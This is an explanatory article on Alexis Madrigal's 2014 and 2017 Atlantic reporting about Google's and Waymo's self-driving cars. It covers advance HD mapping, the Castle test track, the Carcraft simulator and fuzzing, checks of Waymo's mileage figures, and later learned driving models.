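# Alexis Madrigal's Atlantic reporting on Google's and Waymo's self-driving cars

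## Madrigal's articles and the car project they describe

Alexis Madrigal is an American journalist who reported for The Atlantic on how Google, and later its sister company Waymo, developed self-driving cars. His two main articles on the subject appeared in May 2014 and August 2017. The first explained that Google's cars depended on detailed maps, which staff made road by road before any car drove there on its own. For the second, he became the first journalist to see Waymo's simulator, Carcraft, at work, and he toured Castle, the private test ground where the company staged awkward traffic situations for its cars. At the time of both articles, the cars were experimental and usually had a trained person ready at the wheel. Waymo now sells rides with nobody at the wheel in 15 American cities, so readers can compare Madrigal's account with a working system.

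### From robot races to a taxi service

The modern field of self-driving cars grew out of races for driverless vehicles that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran in 2004, 2005 and 2007. The first two were in the desert and the last was on mock city streets. *Inside Google's Quest To Popularize Self-Driving Cars*, a magazine account of the Google team, credits the races with jump-starting the field and filling its laboratories with former contestants. Urmson (2015), who directed Google's car project, gave much the same history in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*.

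Google began that project in 2009, according to Archinect's *Where cars learn how to drive like people*. MIT Technology Review described an early fleet of seven modified Toyota Priuses and one Audi TT, which together had covered more than 140,000 miles, mostly around the San Francisco Bay. By spring 2014, Google put its total at about 700,000 automated miles. In a progress report that spring, *The latest chapter for the self-driving car*, the company said it had spent the past year shifting its focus to city streets, with their jaywalkers, hidden driveways and double-parked trucks. Most of this city driving took place in Google's home town of Mountain View, California.

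The name on the cars changes from Google to Waymo between Madrigal's articles because the project became a separate company. In 2015 Google reorganised itself as a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet. The car project was part of X, the group's long-term research wing, until December 2016, when Alphabet spun it out as Waymo. At first the separation was partly in name only, and Waymo's engineers still worked in X's building when Madrigal visited in 2017.

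Waymo has since become a sizable transport business. In February 2026 it announced $16 billion of new investment at a valuation of $126 billion (*Accelerating our global growth*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the company counted 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times its 2024 volume, and over 400,000 a week by the time of the announcement. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with Waymo service in early September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened to the public. By the end of October, Hong found 15 on Waymo's own map.

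Those figures come from the company. California's regulator collects separate reports from operators. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses them to show that there were 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger. The service's revenue also remains small. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several other ventures took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, according to Hong.

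The project's autonomous mileage has grown greatly since Madrigal's first ride. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reported in October that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles, more than 400 times the 2014 total. The earlier miles also differed in kind because Google's test cars carried someone who could take over.

### How such a car drives

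A self-driving car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Its sensors collect data about its surroundings, and its software identifies objects in the data, predicts how they will move, and plans a path.

The cars' sensors are cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Light travels about a foot in a billionth of a second, so a pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled about 200 feet out and back, and hit something about 100 feet away. Thousands of these measurements in all directions form a cloud of points in the shape of the street. According to MIT Technology Review, the roof lidar on Google's early cars rotated about ten times a second. At 45 miles an hour, a car moves between six and seven feet during one rotation. The Chrysler minivans that Madrigal saw at Castle also had lidars the size of beer cans near the side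 mirrors, and radar at the back.

Perception is the software step that turns this raw data into identified objects such as cars and pedestrians. Madrigal saw each object as a wireframe shape on Waymo's screens. The car must also work out where it is, a problem that Waymo (2020) put first in a guide to the technology for the general public. To do this, the software matches the sensor data against the prior map, a detailed three-dimensional record of the road that staff made before the trip and loaded into the car.

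A self-driving car needs to predict where the objects around it will move, as well as know where they are. Urmson told an audience at the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, that a car that drives on present positions alone is "going to have a bad day". Waymo's software computes several ways each object might move next, and the engineers' display shows them as green lines extending from the wireframes. Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's vice president of engineering, told Madrigal that the software had to work out what other road users intended, not just track their movement.

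Finally, the car chooses a path and speed that fit those predictions and sends commands to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Both excessive caution and recklessness are errors at this stage. A car that stops halfway through a left turn because a bicycle is approaching hits nobody but blocks the junction. In 2017, Madrigal thought Waymo had largely mastered speed and direction and was still working on driving as a social activity.

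While these steps remained unreliable, Google and Waymo put a safety driver in the car, a trained person who could take over from the software. At Castle, a second employee rode in the passenger seat and followed the car's performance on a laptop. Removing the safety driver requires Level 4 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of automation, which means the car needs no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions. Madrigal's 2017 article uses the term a little loosely as shorthand for full autonomy, but the scale reserves Level 5 for a car that could drive itself anywhere a person could. Level 4's limits matter a good deal for Waymo, which still opens its service one city at a time.

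### The articles in order

Madrigal joined The Atlantic in 2010, after writing for Wired. His first long piece on Google and physical roads, *How Google Builds Its Maps* (September 2012), described Ground Truth, a project in which Google assembled the hidden data behind its consumer maps, such as turn restrictions, on-ramps and speed limits. The piece had little to do with robots. Nettler (2012), in *Google Pulls Back the Curtain on its Secretive Maps Program*, noted that Madrigal had exclusive access, and Madrigal presents his visit as the first time Google had let anyone watch the work. A mapping blog republished the piece in January 2013 as *Ground Truth* (Madrigal, 2013) and introduced him as the senior editor in charge of The Atlantic's technology channel.

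The 2012 article already contained the basic idea of the later ones. In a passage that Longreads highlighted, Madrigal discussed Google's decision to send camera cars down every road it could reach, which by then had amounted to five million miles of driving. Each trip produced a track, which showed that a car could take that route, and photographs, from which algorithms extracted the traffic signs. Longreads wrote that Google's interest in a self-driving car suddenly made sense in light of the mapping programme.

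Madrigal's main claim in *The Trick That Makes Google's Self-Driving Cars Work* (2014), which was circulating by 16 May of that year, was that the cars relied on maps made in advance instead of interpreting each street from scratch. Google's teams first drove and mapped every road the cars would use, to a precision of inches. This turned much of a very hard robotics problem into a large but manageable job of data collection. A car that drove smoothly in Mountain View therefore could not do the same in a town that nobody had mapped.

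Andrew Chatham, Google's mapping lead, supplied much of the detail behind the claim. John Leonard, an MIT professor whose team finished fourth in the 2007 DARPA contest, made a similar observation in Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training*. Leonard admired what his colleagues at Google had achieved, but said that building maps in advance, with people marking the stop signs and crosswalks, was very different from releasing a robot into the world with little prior information. An early response to Madrigal's article, Search Engine Land's *Google "Mapping" Real World With Incredible Precision For Self-Driving Cars*, adopted his larger idea that Google was now indexing physical space as it had indexed the web.

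Later in 2014 Madrigal left for Fusion, and by 2017 he was writing for The Atlantic again. *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars* came out that August. Its central claim was that Waymo improved its software in a loop: public driving exposed a difficulty, staff rebuilt the situation at Castle, engineers created thousands of variants of it in Carcraft, and the revised software went back into the cars. Madrigal also argued that the loop depended on human judgement as well as data, because experienced test drivers had developed a feel for what would give the cars trouble.

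Madrigal's 2018 Atlantic articles range from enthusiasm to doubt. In March, *The Most Important Self-Driving Car Announcement Yet* described Waymo's plans for a large commercial fleet. In May, *Uber's Self-Driving Car Didn't Malfunction, It Was Just Bad* covered a competitor's test car that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In December, *7 Arguments Against the Autonomous-Vehicle Utopia* collected objections to the industry's promises.

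### What Madrigal could see for himself

Madrigal got better access and better first-hand evidence with each visit. In May 2014 Google invited him and other reporters to Mountain View, where he rode through the streets in a Lexus fitted with the company's equipment. He watched the operator let go of the wheel, and the car changed lanes, obeyed the lights and made left turns. In 2015, while an editor at Fusion, he rode in Google's small prototype, the Firefly, on the roof of a company building. He later called both rides unremarkable, "which was the point". Both were demonstrations in places that Google had chosen and knew thoroughly. A passenger on such a ride can report that the car drove well that day but cannot tell how often it drives badly.

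In 2017, Madrigal sat in a minivan at Castle while another vehicle cut in front of it at 45 miles an hour. The braking impressed him, but the crew checked the deceleration figures, decided that the manoeuvre had not forced a hard enough stop, and ran it repeatedly from different angles. Watching them showed him what the staff counted as an adequate test, which a press release would be unlikely to convey. He could also describe how Carcraft worked because he had sat beside its creator, James Stout, at the Mountain View offices while a colleague loaded a junction near Phoenix and added synthetic cars and cyclists to it.

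Waymo still controlled the setting, with a company host bringing Madrigal to an unmarked gate and Waymo choosing which employees he could meet. Consumer Reports, whose staff joined a press tour of Castle, described stricter terms. Waymo took reporters' phones before they entered the test cars, banned photographs and had everyone agree not to reveal the site's coordinates. Madrigal's article mentions no such conditions and gives the site's location as the former Castle Air Force Base near Atwater.

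Madrigal's feature reported 25,000 virtual cars running at any time, 8 million simulated miles a day and 20,000 scenarios derived from staged tests. These figures came from Waymo, and he had no way to audit them. He could see that the simulator ran, but not how accurately its results predicted behaviour on the road or which failures the company had not shown him.

Madrigal did ask outsiders for comment, but their comments provide only limited confirmation. Huei Peng, who directed the University of Michigan's centre for automated vehicles, called the 20,000 scenarios impressive, but he got the figure from Madrigal and at first misheard it as 2,000. Chris Dixon, who placed Waymo "at the very top", was a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in a simulation company. The most useful comment came from Chris Gerdes of Stanford. He had praised Waymo's lead eighteen months earlier, but by August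 2017 he had seen several competitors with solid simulation programmes and thought that Waymo "no longer looks so unique in this respect".

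## How Google's cars relied on maps made in advance

The car that gave Madrigal a smooth ride through Mountain View relied on a map made in advance, which held far more detail than Google Maps shows a driver. The map included the position and height of every curb and the height of each traffic signal above the road. It also included information that no sensor could pick up, such as implied speed limits. In a passage that Search Engine Land reprinted, Chatham, the mapping lead, told Madrigal that the map was "any geographic information that we can tell the car in advance".

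### From the survey drive to the automated trip

To make its maps, Google first had a person drive the roads. Lee Gomes's Slate article about the project's limits, *Google self-driving car* (2014), described a special vehicle that scanned each road in repeated passes. According to an extract in the blog post *Moravec's Paradox and self-driving cars* (2014), people and computers then checked every square foot of the data to make sure they had captured the stop signs, crosswalks, lane markings and streetlights. The New York Times' *Google's Road Map to Global Domination* (2013) reported that the survey sensors could measure the thickness of the painted lines on the road. Google stored the finished map in a data centre and copied the part the car needed to its hard drive before the trip.

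The car then had to find its place on the map, and GPS was not accurate enough for this. Edge (2013), in *ELC*, reports that Chatham told Linux developers in a February 2013 talk that the GPS data was "awful", with an error of 5 metres on a good day and 30 metres at other times. A freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so even the smaller error could place the car in the wrong lane.

Lidar closed most of that gap. The roof sensor collected 100,000 points on each rotation, or about a million a second. According to Chatham, each point was accurate to 5 centimetres, and the map had a resolution of 10 centimetres, about 1/37 of the width of a lane. Brad Templeton, who writes about robotic cars, noted that matching the points to the map located the car even without GPS, although GPS made it faster. The error in the car's position also depended on how well the software matched the points to the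 map.

Google added a logical description of the roads, derived from Google Maps data, to this detailed survey. The map also recorded altitude, which helped the software recognise roadside trees and plan acceleration on hills.

Once the software had located the car, it could compare the live scan with the stored map. Chatham told Madrigal that the map described what the world should look like when it was empty, and that the software had to identify how the real street differed. Because points that matched a mapped curb or pole needed little further processing, the software could focus on unmatched points, which might belong to a pedestrian or a parked van.

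In his 2013 talk, Chatham said that driving was then largely a matter of two rules: keep near the centre of the lane unless something blocks it, and go no faster than the vehicle in front. The job was harder than these rules suggest, because maps could not help much with how to behave around other drivers. Chatham said that a lot of driving was "social", and that the car had to learn to edge forward at a four-way stop because nobody there follows the official rules.

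Chatham placed the design between two older ideas. A car that carries all its intelligence on board must be ready for anything, so it tends to drive slowly and cautiously. A road with built-in guidance can serve much simpler cars, but nobody wants to pay for such roads before the cars exist. Google's map was a "virtual infrastructure" that gave the car some of the benefits of a smart road without construction.

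### Why a mapped traffic light is easier to read

Traffic lights are the clearest example of how the map helped. Peter Norvig, Google's head of research, told The New York Times that picking a light out of a scene and deciding whether it was red, yellow or green was a hard problem for computer vision. He said that recognising the colour of a light "that you already know is there" was trivially easy.

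Without a map, the software has to search the whole camera image for a traffic signal, a small lit object, and reject brake lights, shop signs and reflections before it can judge the colour. With a map, it has the signal's position in three dimensions as well as the car's own position and heading. It can then use simple geometry to work out where the signal should appear in the image, and only has to classify that patch. Chatham said that the general vision problem was unsolved, but that Google's cameras only looked for things with known shapes, sizes and likely positions.

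This shortcut requires an accurate estimate of the car's position and heading. A one-degree error in heading shifts the expected position of a traffic signal 50 metres away by almost a metre, roughly the height of the signal itself.

Maps also helped the software predict what other vehicles would do. Urmson traced this use to the 2007 DARPA contest, where maps let the competing vehicles anticipate each other's likely paths at junctions and save some of their limited computing power. In a later example from Waymo, a car approaches a junction from a side street. Because the map records a stop sign there, the software can treat a car that is going too fast to stop as a danger before it enters the junction.

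### Crawling the streets

Madrigal compared this mapping to the way Google had "crawled" the web. A search engine copies web pages in advance, so that each query searches the copy instead of the live web. Google's survey cars made a similar copy of the street, and the test cars used it as they drove. The comparison explains well why a search company had an advantage in building cars. It fits less well on labour, because software fetches web pages by itself, while every road needed a driver and people to check the results. An outdated street map is also more serious than an outdated search result, because it could send a car through a red light.

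When Madrigal took his ride, Google had mapped only about 2,000 of the roughly 4 million miles of public road in the United States, or 0.05%. The cars' 700,000 miles on those roads average 350 passes over each mile, though there must have been far more passes near the company's headquarters. Gomes put the mapped total at a few thousand miles, and complained that Google's favourite statistic was those same miles "driven over and over again". The complaint was fair, because the 700,000 miles were much better evidence of how the cars drove on familiar streets than of how they would drive on new ones.

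Gomes also reported that Google had admitted its mapping process was too inefficient for the whole country. Oreskovic (2015), in *Silicon Valley debate on self-driving cars*, quoted the analyst Egil Juliussen's estimate that a national map could easily cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take five to seven years. In hindsight, the cost looks like a smaller problem than keeping the map current, since streets keep changing after they are surveyed. A $400 million map would cost $100 a mile, and Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026.

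### The dispute over dependence on maps

John Leonard, the MIT professor who contrasted Google's cars with a robot that has little prior information, worked on an alternative called simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. A vehicle using SLAM builds its map while it drives. Leonard did not present this as a full answer either. He told Scientific American that the last few per cent of driving required common-sense reasoning that "no amount of pre-mapping" could supply. Urmson, by contrast, described advance mapping as a way to "bootstrap some common sense into the car", but he conceded that the car of that time would probably be confused if a transport department shifted the lanes by half a width.

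Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University argued that detailed maps were unnecessary. In 2013, his team's modified Cadillac drove 33 miles to the local airport without a three-dimensional map. However, Oreskovic reported that the trip relied on some sensors mounted on street lights. This weakens the evidence, because the team had prepared the road instead of a map. Rajkumar thought his approach could handle 90% of cases and that the rest would take longer.

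Gomes's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (MIT Technology Review, 2014) gave the most damaging example. If a new stop light appeared overnight, Google's car would not know to obey it, though it would still slow or stop for any traffic or obstacle its sensors detected. Google said the cars could identify almost all unmapped stop signs, a feature it had added for construction sites, but at an unmapped four-way stop the car might resort to driving very slowly. Alberto Broggi, who studied autonomous driving at the University of Parma, worried about how such a system would respond to any changed route.

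A company that rents out portable traffic lights told Gomes that it routinely towed them to road works and switched them on, so a driver could find a light in the evening that had not been there in the morning. A Google spokesperson replied, "We will have to be ready for that."

Google responded by improving the car's ability to read its surroundings. At a conference in July 2014, Urmson showed a video of a prototype passing through a real construction zone with flashing arrow signs. The car also stopped when a Google employee, posing as a construction worker, waved a hand-held stop sign, according to MIT Technology Review's *Urban Jungle a Tough Challenge for Google's Autonomous Cars* (2014). The video showed that the car could read a sign that was not on a map, but not how reliably it could do so. A month later, Urmson said he could still build a construction zone that would "befuddle the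 car". To keep the maps current, he said, a car alerted the mapping team when it encountered an unexpected pole or sign. He also said he saw no particular roadblock to mapping the country.

Templeton offered another reply in *Are today's challenges of making robocars dealbreakers?*. He wrote that computer vision was worse than people at recognising everything in a scene but quite good at recognising specific things, so engineers could train it to spot unmapped signals. This seems the best answer to Gomes. The ignored stop light was a serious gap in the 2014 car, but a car can carry a map and also look for lights missing from it.

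### What maps do for Waymo now

Waymo continued to use maps made in advance and automated much of their upkeep. Its 2020 guide describes the same first steps as in 2014: people drive sensor-equipped cars down each street, and staff test the map before the fleet receives it. The maps had also come to include more local details, such as San Francisco's "Safety Zones", where a car may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 miles an hour. Elsewhere, the maps distinguished driveways from shop shutters that look like them.

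By then the cars did much of the map checking. When a car's sensor data disagreed with the map, the car could reroute and alert the operations centre and the other cars at once. For lasting changes, such as a new crosswalk, the cars uploaded the data automatically, and the mapping team checked some of it before the fleet received the update. This addresses much of Broggi's worry, but only for changes the software detects. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a study of cars on a campus, still describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem.

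Waymo now calls its prior maps high-definition or HD maps, and describes them more modestly than Chatham did. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) treats the map as another input alongside the sensors, "acting as a mental memory". The map is most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and it frees the onboard computer to deal with anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Chatham described the same division of labour, but the software now has to cope when the map and the sensors disagree.

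Waymo also uses machine learning to make maps. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, that takes in camera, lidar and radar data and produces HD maps, predictions and driving paths. The model also keeps an explicit record of road features, which a separate safety check on the car can use to test a proposed path.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that better AI could not fully compensate for missing HD maps (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Some rivals say such maps are unnecessary. Axios pointed out that Waymo's position favours a company with a long head start, which is a reason to treat Thirumalai's statement with some caution.

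Waymo still begins in a new city with people driving. In February 2026 it announced it would start driving Jaguar cars manually around Sacramento to familiarize its system with the city. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company then compares the software's driving with a proven baseline, adjusts the software for local peculiarities and validates the result. Employees ride without a driver before the public does. These last steps can go quickly. On 8 July 2026 Waymo said it would soon begin driverless trips for employees in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, less than two months before the public openings there.

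*Safe, Routine, Ready* says that each new city needs fewer adjustments but does not mention maps, so it is unclear how much of the early manual driving is for mapping and how much is for testing the software on unfamiliar streets.

### Whether learned driving models reduce the need

Waymo researchers have built a driving model that uses no HD map. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapts Google's Gemini, a model trained on text and images, to plan a car's path. The model receives video from cameras around the car, the car's recent positions and a simple route command such as "turn left", and predicts a series of points for the car to follow. When prompted, it can also draw the drivable lanes from the camera images, in effect making a small map on the spot.

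On a Waymo planning benchmark, the researchers measured how far each predicted path strayed from the recorded one over five seconds. The basic EMMA had an error of 0.681 metres, compared with 0.696 for MotionLM, an older planner that received a manually prepared map of the lanes. Wayformer, another older planner, had the lowest error of the three at 0.628 metres. EMMA clearly outperformed both older planners only after training on Waymo's internal collection of 24 million driving scenarios and adding step-by-step reasoning, which cut its error to 0.543 metres.

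A learned model can match or beat planners that use maps at predicting a path on recorded drives. This doesn't show that it could drive in traffic without a map, because in this test a poor prediction never changes what happens next. EMMA also used no lidar or radar, looked at no more than four video frames at a time, and was difficult to run fast enough on a car. In one failure that Hwang and colleagues published, EMMA missed a lane merge further down the road, perhaps because the painted arrow had worn away. A map made in advance would have included the merge regardless of the paint's condition.

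Other research suggests that learned models still benefit from advance knowledge, though it may not have to come from an HD map. *PriorEye* (2026) found that adding HD maps improved an end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into a driving path. Stored street-level photographs along the route improved it more, by 3.7 points on the benchmark's driving score, and needed only the centre lines of the lanes. This kind of map would be much cheaper, but someone would still have to drive the road first.

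Broggi's concern about changed roads also applies to learned models, which can rely too heavily on a map. *NavMapFusion* (2025) combined live sensor data with ordinary navigation maps and sometimes left out road features that were visible to its sensors because the map lacked them. When the researchers deleted more than about 70% of the map's lines, the model did worse than with no map. Training it on incomplete maps reduced the problem.

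Madrigal's central finding has held up better than the objections to it. Waymo still surveys streets before it offers rides on them, and its cars still use a stored map of the road so that they can focus on whatever has changed. The hand labour that mapping required in 2014 is out of date, and so is the fear that mapping would keep the cars near Mountain View. It is harder to judge whether the cars still need maps or only benefit greatly from them, because Waymo's account of its AI lessons calls maps "incredibly helpful" but gives no figures for how its current cars perform without one.

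## How Waymo staged and simulated difficult driving

Madrigal's *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars* centers on how Waymo responded when one of its test cars struggled at a multilane roundabout in Austin, Texas. A map made in advance can show a car every lane of a roundabout, but not how to merge with the drivers already in it. Waymo already had a single-lane roundabout at Castle, and its staff thought they had prepared the cars for roundabouts, but the car could not handle the speed and complexity of the Austin traffic.

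Waymo built a two-lane copy at Castle, where staff drove other vehicles around the self-driving car and recorded the runs. In Carcraft, engineers varied the recorded encounters, such as one car cutting off another, and then revised the driving software. According to Waymo's October 2017 safety report, *On The Road to Fully Self-Driving*, the company tested new software first in simulation, then in a few vehicles at the test track, and then on a set route on public roads before updating the whole fleet.

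Madrigal ends with the new software heading back to the roundabout in Texas, but he does not report how it did there. The example therefore explains the method well but is weak evidence that it worked.

The safety report gives a fuller example from a junction in Mesa, Arizona, where a flashing yellow arrow lets drivers turn left across five lanes when they find a gap. Turning too early endangers oncoming traffic, and waiting too long annoys the drivers behind. Engineers copied the junction in the simulator and varied the oncoming speeds and the timing of the lights. By Waymo's account, the revised software made the car inch forward and turn in behind the oncoming traffic. Engineers could then try the same behaviour at every flashing yellow arrow the fleet had encountered.

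### Staged tests at Castle

Structured testing, in which staff stage chosen traffic situations on closed roads, began in a car park opposite the Shoreline Amphitheatre in Mountain View. Stephanie Villegas, who joined the project as a test driver in 2011, took a truckload of props there every week with a few other drivers. They could not drive fast or use traffic lights there, and they had to leave when a band came to play.

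At Castle, the team had 91 acres of expressway, residential streets, cul-de-sacs and a railway crossing. The site has hardly any buildings, and Slate's *Google Built a Fake City for Its Self-Driving Cars* (2017) mentions a row of driveways with no houses. Villegas also wanted a street with parallel parking, because people often stepped out between parked cars in the suburban centres she knew. Staff called "foxes", from "faux", played the other road users by driving, cycling, jaywalking and holding up stop signs.

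The 45 mph cut-in that Madrigal rode through took several attempts because the crew wanted braking of a particular strength, between a hard stop at a traffic light and an emergency stop. Small differences in the other driver's manoeuvre greatly change how much braking is needed. If the other car pulls in at a distance *d* ahead and is slower by a speed *v*, the car behind must decelerate at a rate of at least *v*²/2*d* to avoid a collision. For example, a car that cuts in 10 metres ahead while travelling 10 mph slower requires only gentle braking, about 1 metre per second squared. A car travelling 20 mph slower requires hard braking, about 4 metres per second squared. Halving the gap as well raises this to 8, close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. The crew referred to working through such differences as getting "coverage".

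In less dramatic tests, pedestrians threw a basketball into the road, and a car backed out of a driveway while another vehicle blocked the view. Consumer Reports watched four foxes play a careless removal crew who spilled boxes in front of the self-driving car. It stopped, let an oncoming vehicle pass and drove around them. The crew repeated the scene twice with slightly different timing, but Villegas would not tell reporters how many repetitions a test needed.

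Waymo had turned its Castle tests into more than 20,000 simulation scenarios by October 2017. Waymo (2020) reported that the scenario library held over 40,000, not counting variations, and that Castle covered 113 acres. Staff took ideas for scenarios from crash databases, test drivers' experiences, new software functions and colleagues' suggestions. Crash data helps set priorities, since four types of crash made up 84% of the total in American figures published in 2015. It is harder to say whether 40,000 scenarios are enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing staff at nine companies in Europe and Asia, none of whom reported an established way to decide when a set of scenarios was complete or realistic enough.

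Waymo also described using Castle to check its simulator, by restaging scenarios that the software had already completed in simulation and looking for small differences in the vehicle's behaviour. This reverses the loop Madrigal described, and it matters because a simulator can repeat an error millions of times. Waymo's account includes no results from these comparisons.

### How Carcraft worked

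Stout created Carcraft to play back drives the cars had recorded. Engineers mainly used it to study moments when a safety driver had taken over. In a filing to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Waymo (2016) explained that it replayed each incident to predict what the car would have done without the driver's intervention. Engineers could also change the timing, speeds and angles to see whether a slightly different encounter would have been dangerous.

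Simple replay has a serious weakness, because the recorded traffic cannot respond to the simulated car. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier than the old version did, the recorded car behind keeps to its original path and may pass through the simulated car. Waymo now considers simple replay insufficient and favours closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to what the car does.

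Carcraft already had some of this ability in 2017. It contained models of Austin, Mountain View and Phoenix, with their lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights. Engineers could add a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist from a menu of objects, which also included a "bird_squirrel". They could let these road users follow behaviour that Waymo had modelled from millions of miles of public driving, or script their exact movements when they wanted an identical cut-in each time.

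Other people's behaviour was the hardest thing to simulate. Dolgov told Madrigal that simulating it was very similar to predicting it on the road. This similarity saves work, but if engineers use the same mistaken idea of how cyclists behave in both the simulator and the car's software, the simulated cyclists will behave as the software predicts and the test will miss the fault.

Waymo called running a scenario with many combinations of values "fuzzing." Engineers entered reasonable ranges for quantities such as speed and arrival time, and Carcraft ran all the combinations. A four-way stop near Phoenix produced 800 variants. Madrigal does not list the values used, so the table below is an invented example that gives the same total.

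| What changes (illustration only) | Values tried | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two cars' arrivals | 5 | 5 |
| Speed of the other car | 4 | 20 |
| How long the other car stops | 5 | 100 |
| When a cyclist reaches the junction | 8 | 800 |

One more quantity with five values would raise the total to 4,000. Waymo (2018) reported a peak rate of 2,000 complex scenarios a second, fast enough to run the original 800 variants in less than half a second. Finding the useful results was harder than running the simulations. Engineers looked for runs in which the car got stuck, took too long to decide or braked outside the right range. Dolgov said that a development cycle that had once taken weeks now took minutes.

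Fuzzing varies only the quantities someone has chosen, so a loose dog will not appear in any of the 800 runs unless an engineer adds one.

### Checking the mileage figures

Madrigal's daily figures of 8 million virtual miles and 25,000 virtual cars are consistent with each other. They work out to 320 miles per car, or about 13 miles an hour around the clock, which is a believable average for city streets. However, he presented the figures as typical, while Waymo's safety report gave them as maximums. Consumer Reports was told 10 million miles a day for the same number of cars.

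The annual total is less certain. Madrigal wrote that Waymo's cars drove 2.5 billion virtual miles in 2016, an average of 6.8 million a day. But Korosec (2016), in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have More Driving Experience Than Any Human*, reported a little more than 3 million a day that October, or about 1.1 billion a year. The following February, Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) gave the 2016 total as "over a billion". Waymo's October 2017 safety report then gave 2.5 billion for 2016, and a month later Waymo (2017) used the same number for "the last year alone". Perhaps the larger figure covered twelve months that ran into 2017. "Over a billion" is the safer figure for calendar 2016.

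Madrigal compared the 2.5 billion simulated miles with "a little over 3 million" miles on real roads, a ratio of roughly 800 to one. The road figure looks like a running total rather than a figure for 2016. Google had announced 2 million miles in all by October 2016, and Waymo's filing put the total at 2.3 million by the end of November. Madrigal was therefore comparing one year of simulation with about eight years of driving.

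A fairer comparison, over roughly the same period, shows an even larger gap between virtual and real mileage. Waymo counted 2.7 billion virtual miles in 2017. Its real-world total rose by about 1.7 million miles between the end of November 2016 and the start of 2018, when it stood at 4 million according to Waymo (2019). That is about 1,600 virtual miles for each real one.

The totals kept growing. Waymo's *On The Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2020) reports more than 15 billion virtual miles and 20 million real ones. These totals are poor measures of progress because another run through an easy junction adds as many miles as a run through a new and difficult one. Waymo said it concentrated on difficult miles, but the totals do not separate them from easy ones.

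### Simulating whole trips

Waymo introduced another simulator, Simulation City, in 2021 to simulate whole journeys as well as single encounters. Longer simulations need a steady supply of new traffic. Tan, Lambert and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo researchers, noted in *SceneDiffuser++* that most simulations start from recorded events shorter than ten seconds. If a simulation continues beyond the recording, the original vehicles drive away and nothing replaces them. A simulated car that turns off the recorded route can soon be on an empty street.

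Tan and colleagues used a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible traffic scene remains. For each road user, the model predicts a position, a direction, a size and a value for whether that road user is present. Changing this value can add a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus or remove a car that has left the area. The model also generates traffic lights and their changes. They trained it on 9.1-second clips, then ran it repeatedly on its own output to simulate much longer trips.

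Vanhoucke's 2025 slides, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, showed a learned Waymo traffic model whose simulated cars came too close to pedestrians and to the vehicles ahead until researchers tuned it to human preferences. Tan and colleagues noted that an earlier model, which controlled both the self-driving car and everyone around it, might coordinate their movements in ways that real strangers could not. The newer design controls the self-driving car separately from everyone else.

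### Skipped perception

In most Carcraft runs in 2017, engineers skipped perception and told the software where objects such as pedestrians were. Stout justified this with tests in which the cars had recognised a wide variety of pedestrians. The shortcut let engineers study driving decisions separately, but it undermines Madrigal's claim that, for the software, deciding in simulation "is the same as" deciding in the real world. On a street, the software may receive a pedestrian's position late, slightly wrong or not at all. In its filing, Waymo attributed 20 of the 124 takeovers it reported in California that year to a "perception discrepancy".

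*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) shows how much this can matter in a small independent experiment. The researchers drove a model car around an indoor track and compared it with a simulated copy. On the harder layout, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the model car failed four of eight runs, while the simulated car completed all eight. When the researchers gave the software the obstacles' true positions, both cars completed every run. The simulator's artificial sensor data had been too clean to expose the perception faults.

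The opposite happened with a second driving system, which steered directly from camera images. It failed all five simulated runs on that layout but none of the five real ones. These were short tests of a toy-sized car, so the failure rates cannot be applied to Waymo, but they show that a simulator can both miss real faults and produce false ones.

Wider evidence is thin. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Only 61 used more than one of the main kinds of measure, such as sensor accuracy, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. A closer match in one respect, such as more realistic images, does not show that a car will pass or fail the same tests on a road. Practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues said a simulator may be good enough to test planning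 but unsuitable for testing perception. That distinction makes Waymo's shortcut reasonable, but it does not fully support Madrigal's conclusion.

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo introduced in February 2026, generates the missing sensor data. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive three-dimensional scenes, and adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the traffic or describe different weather in words. They can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

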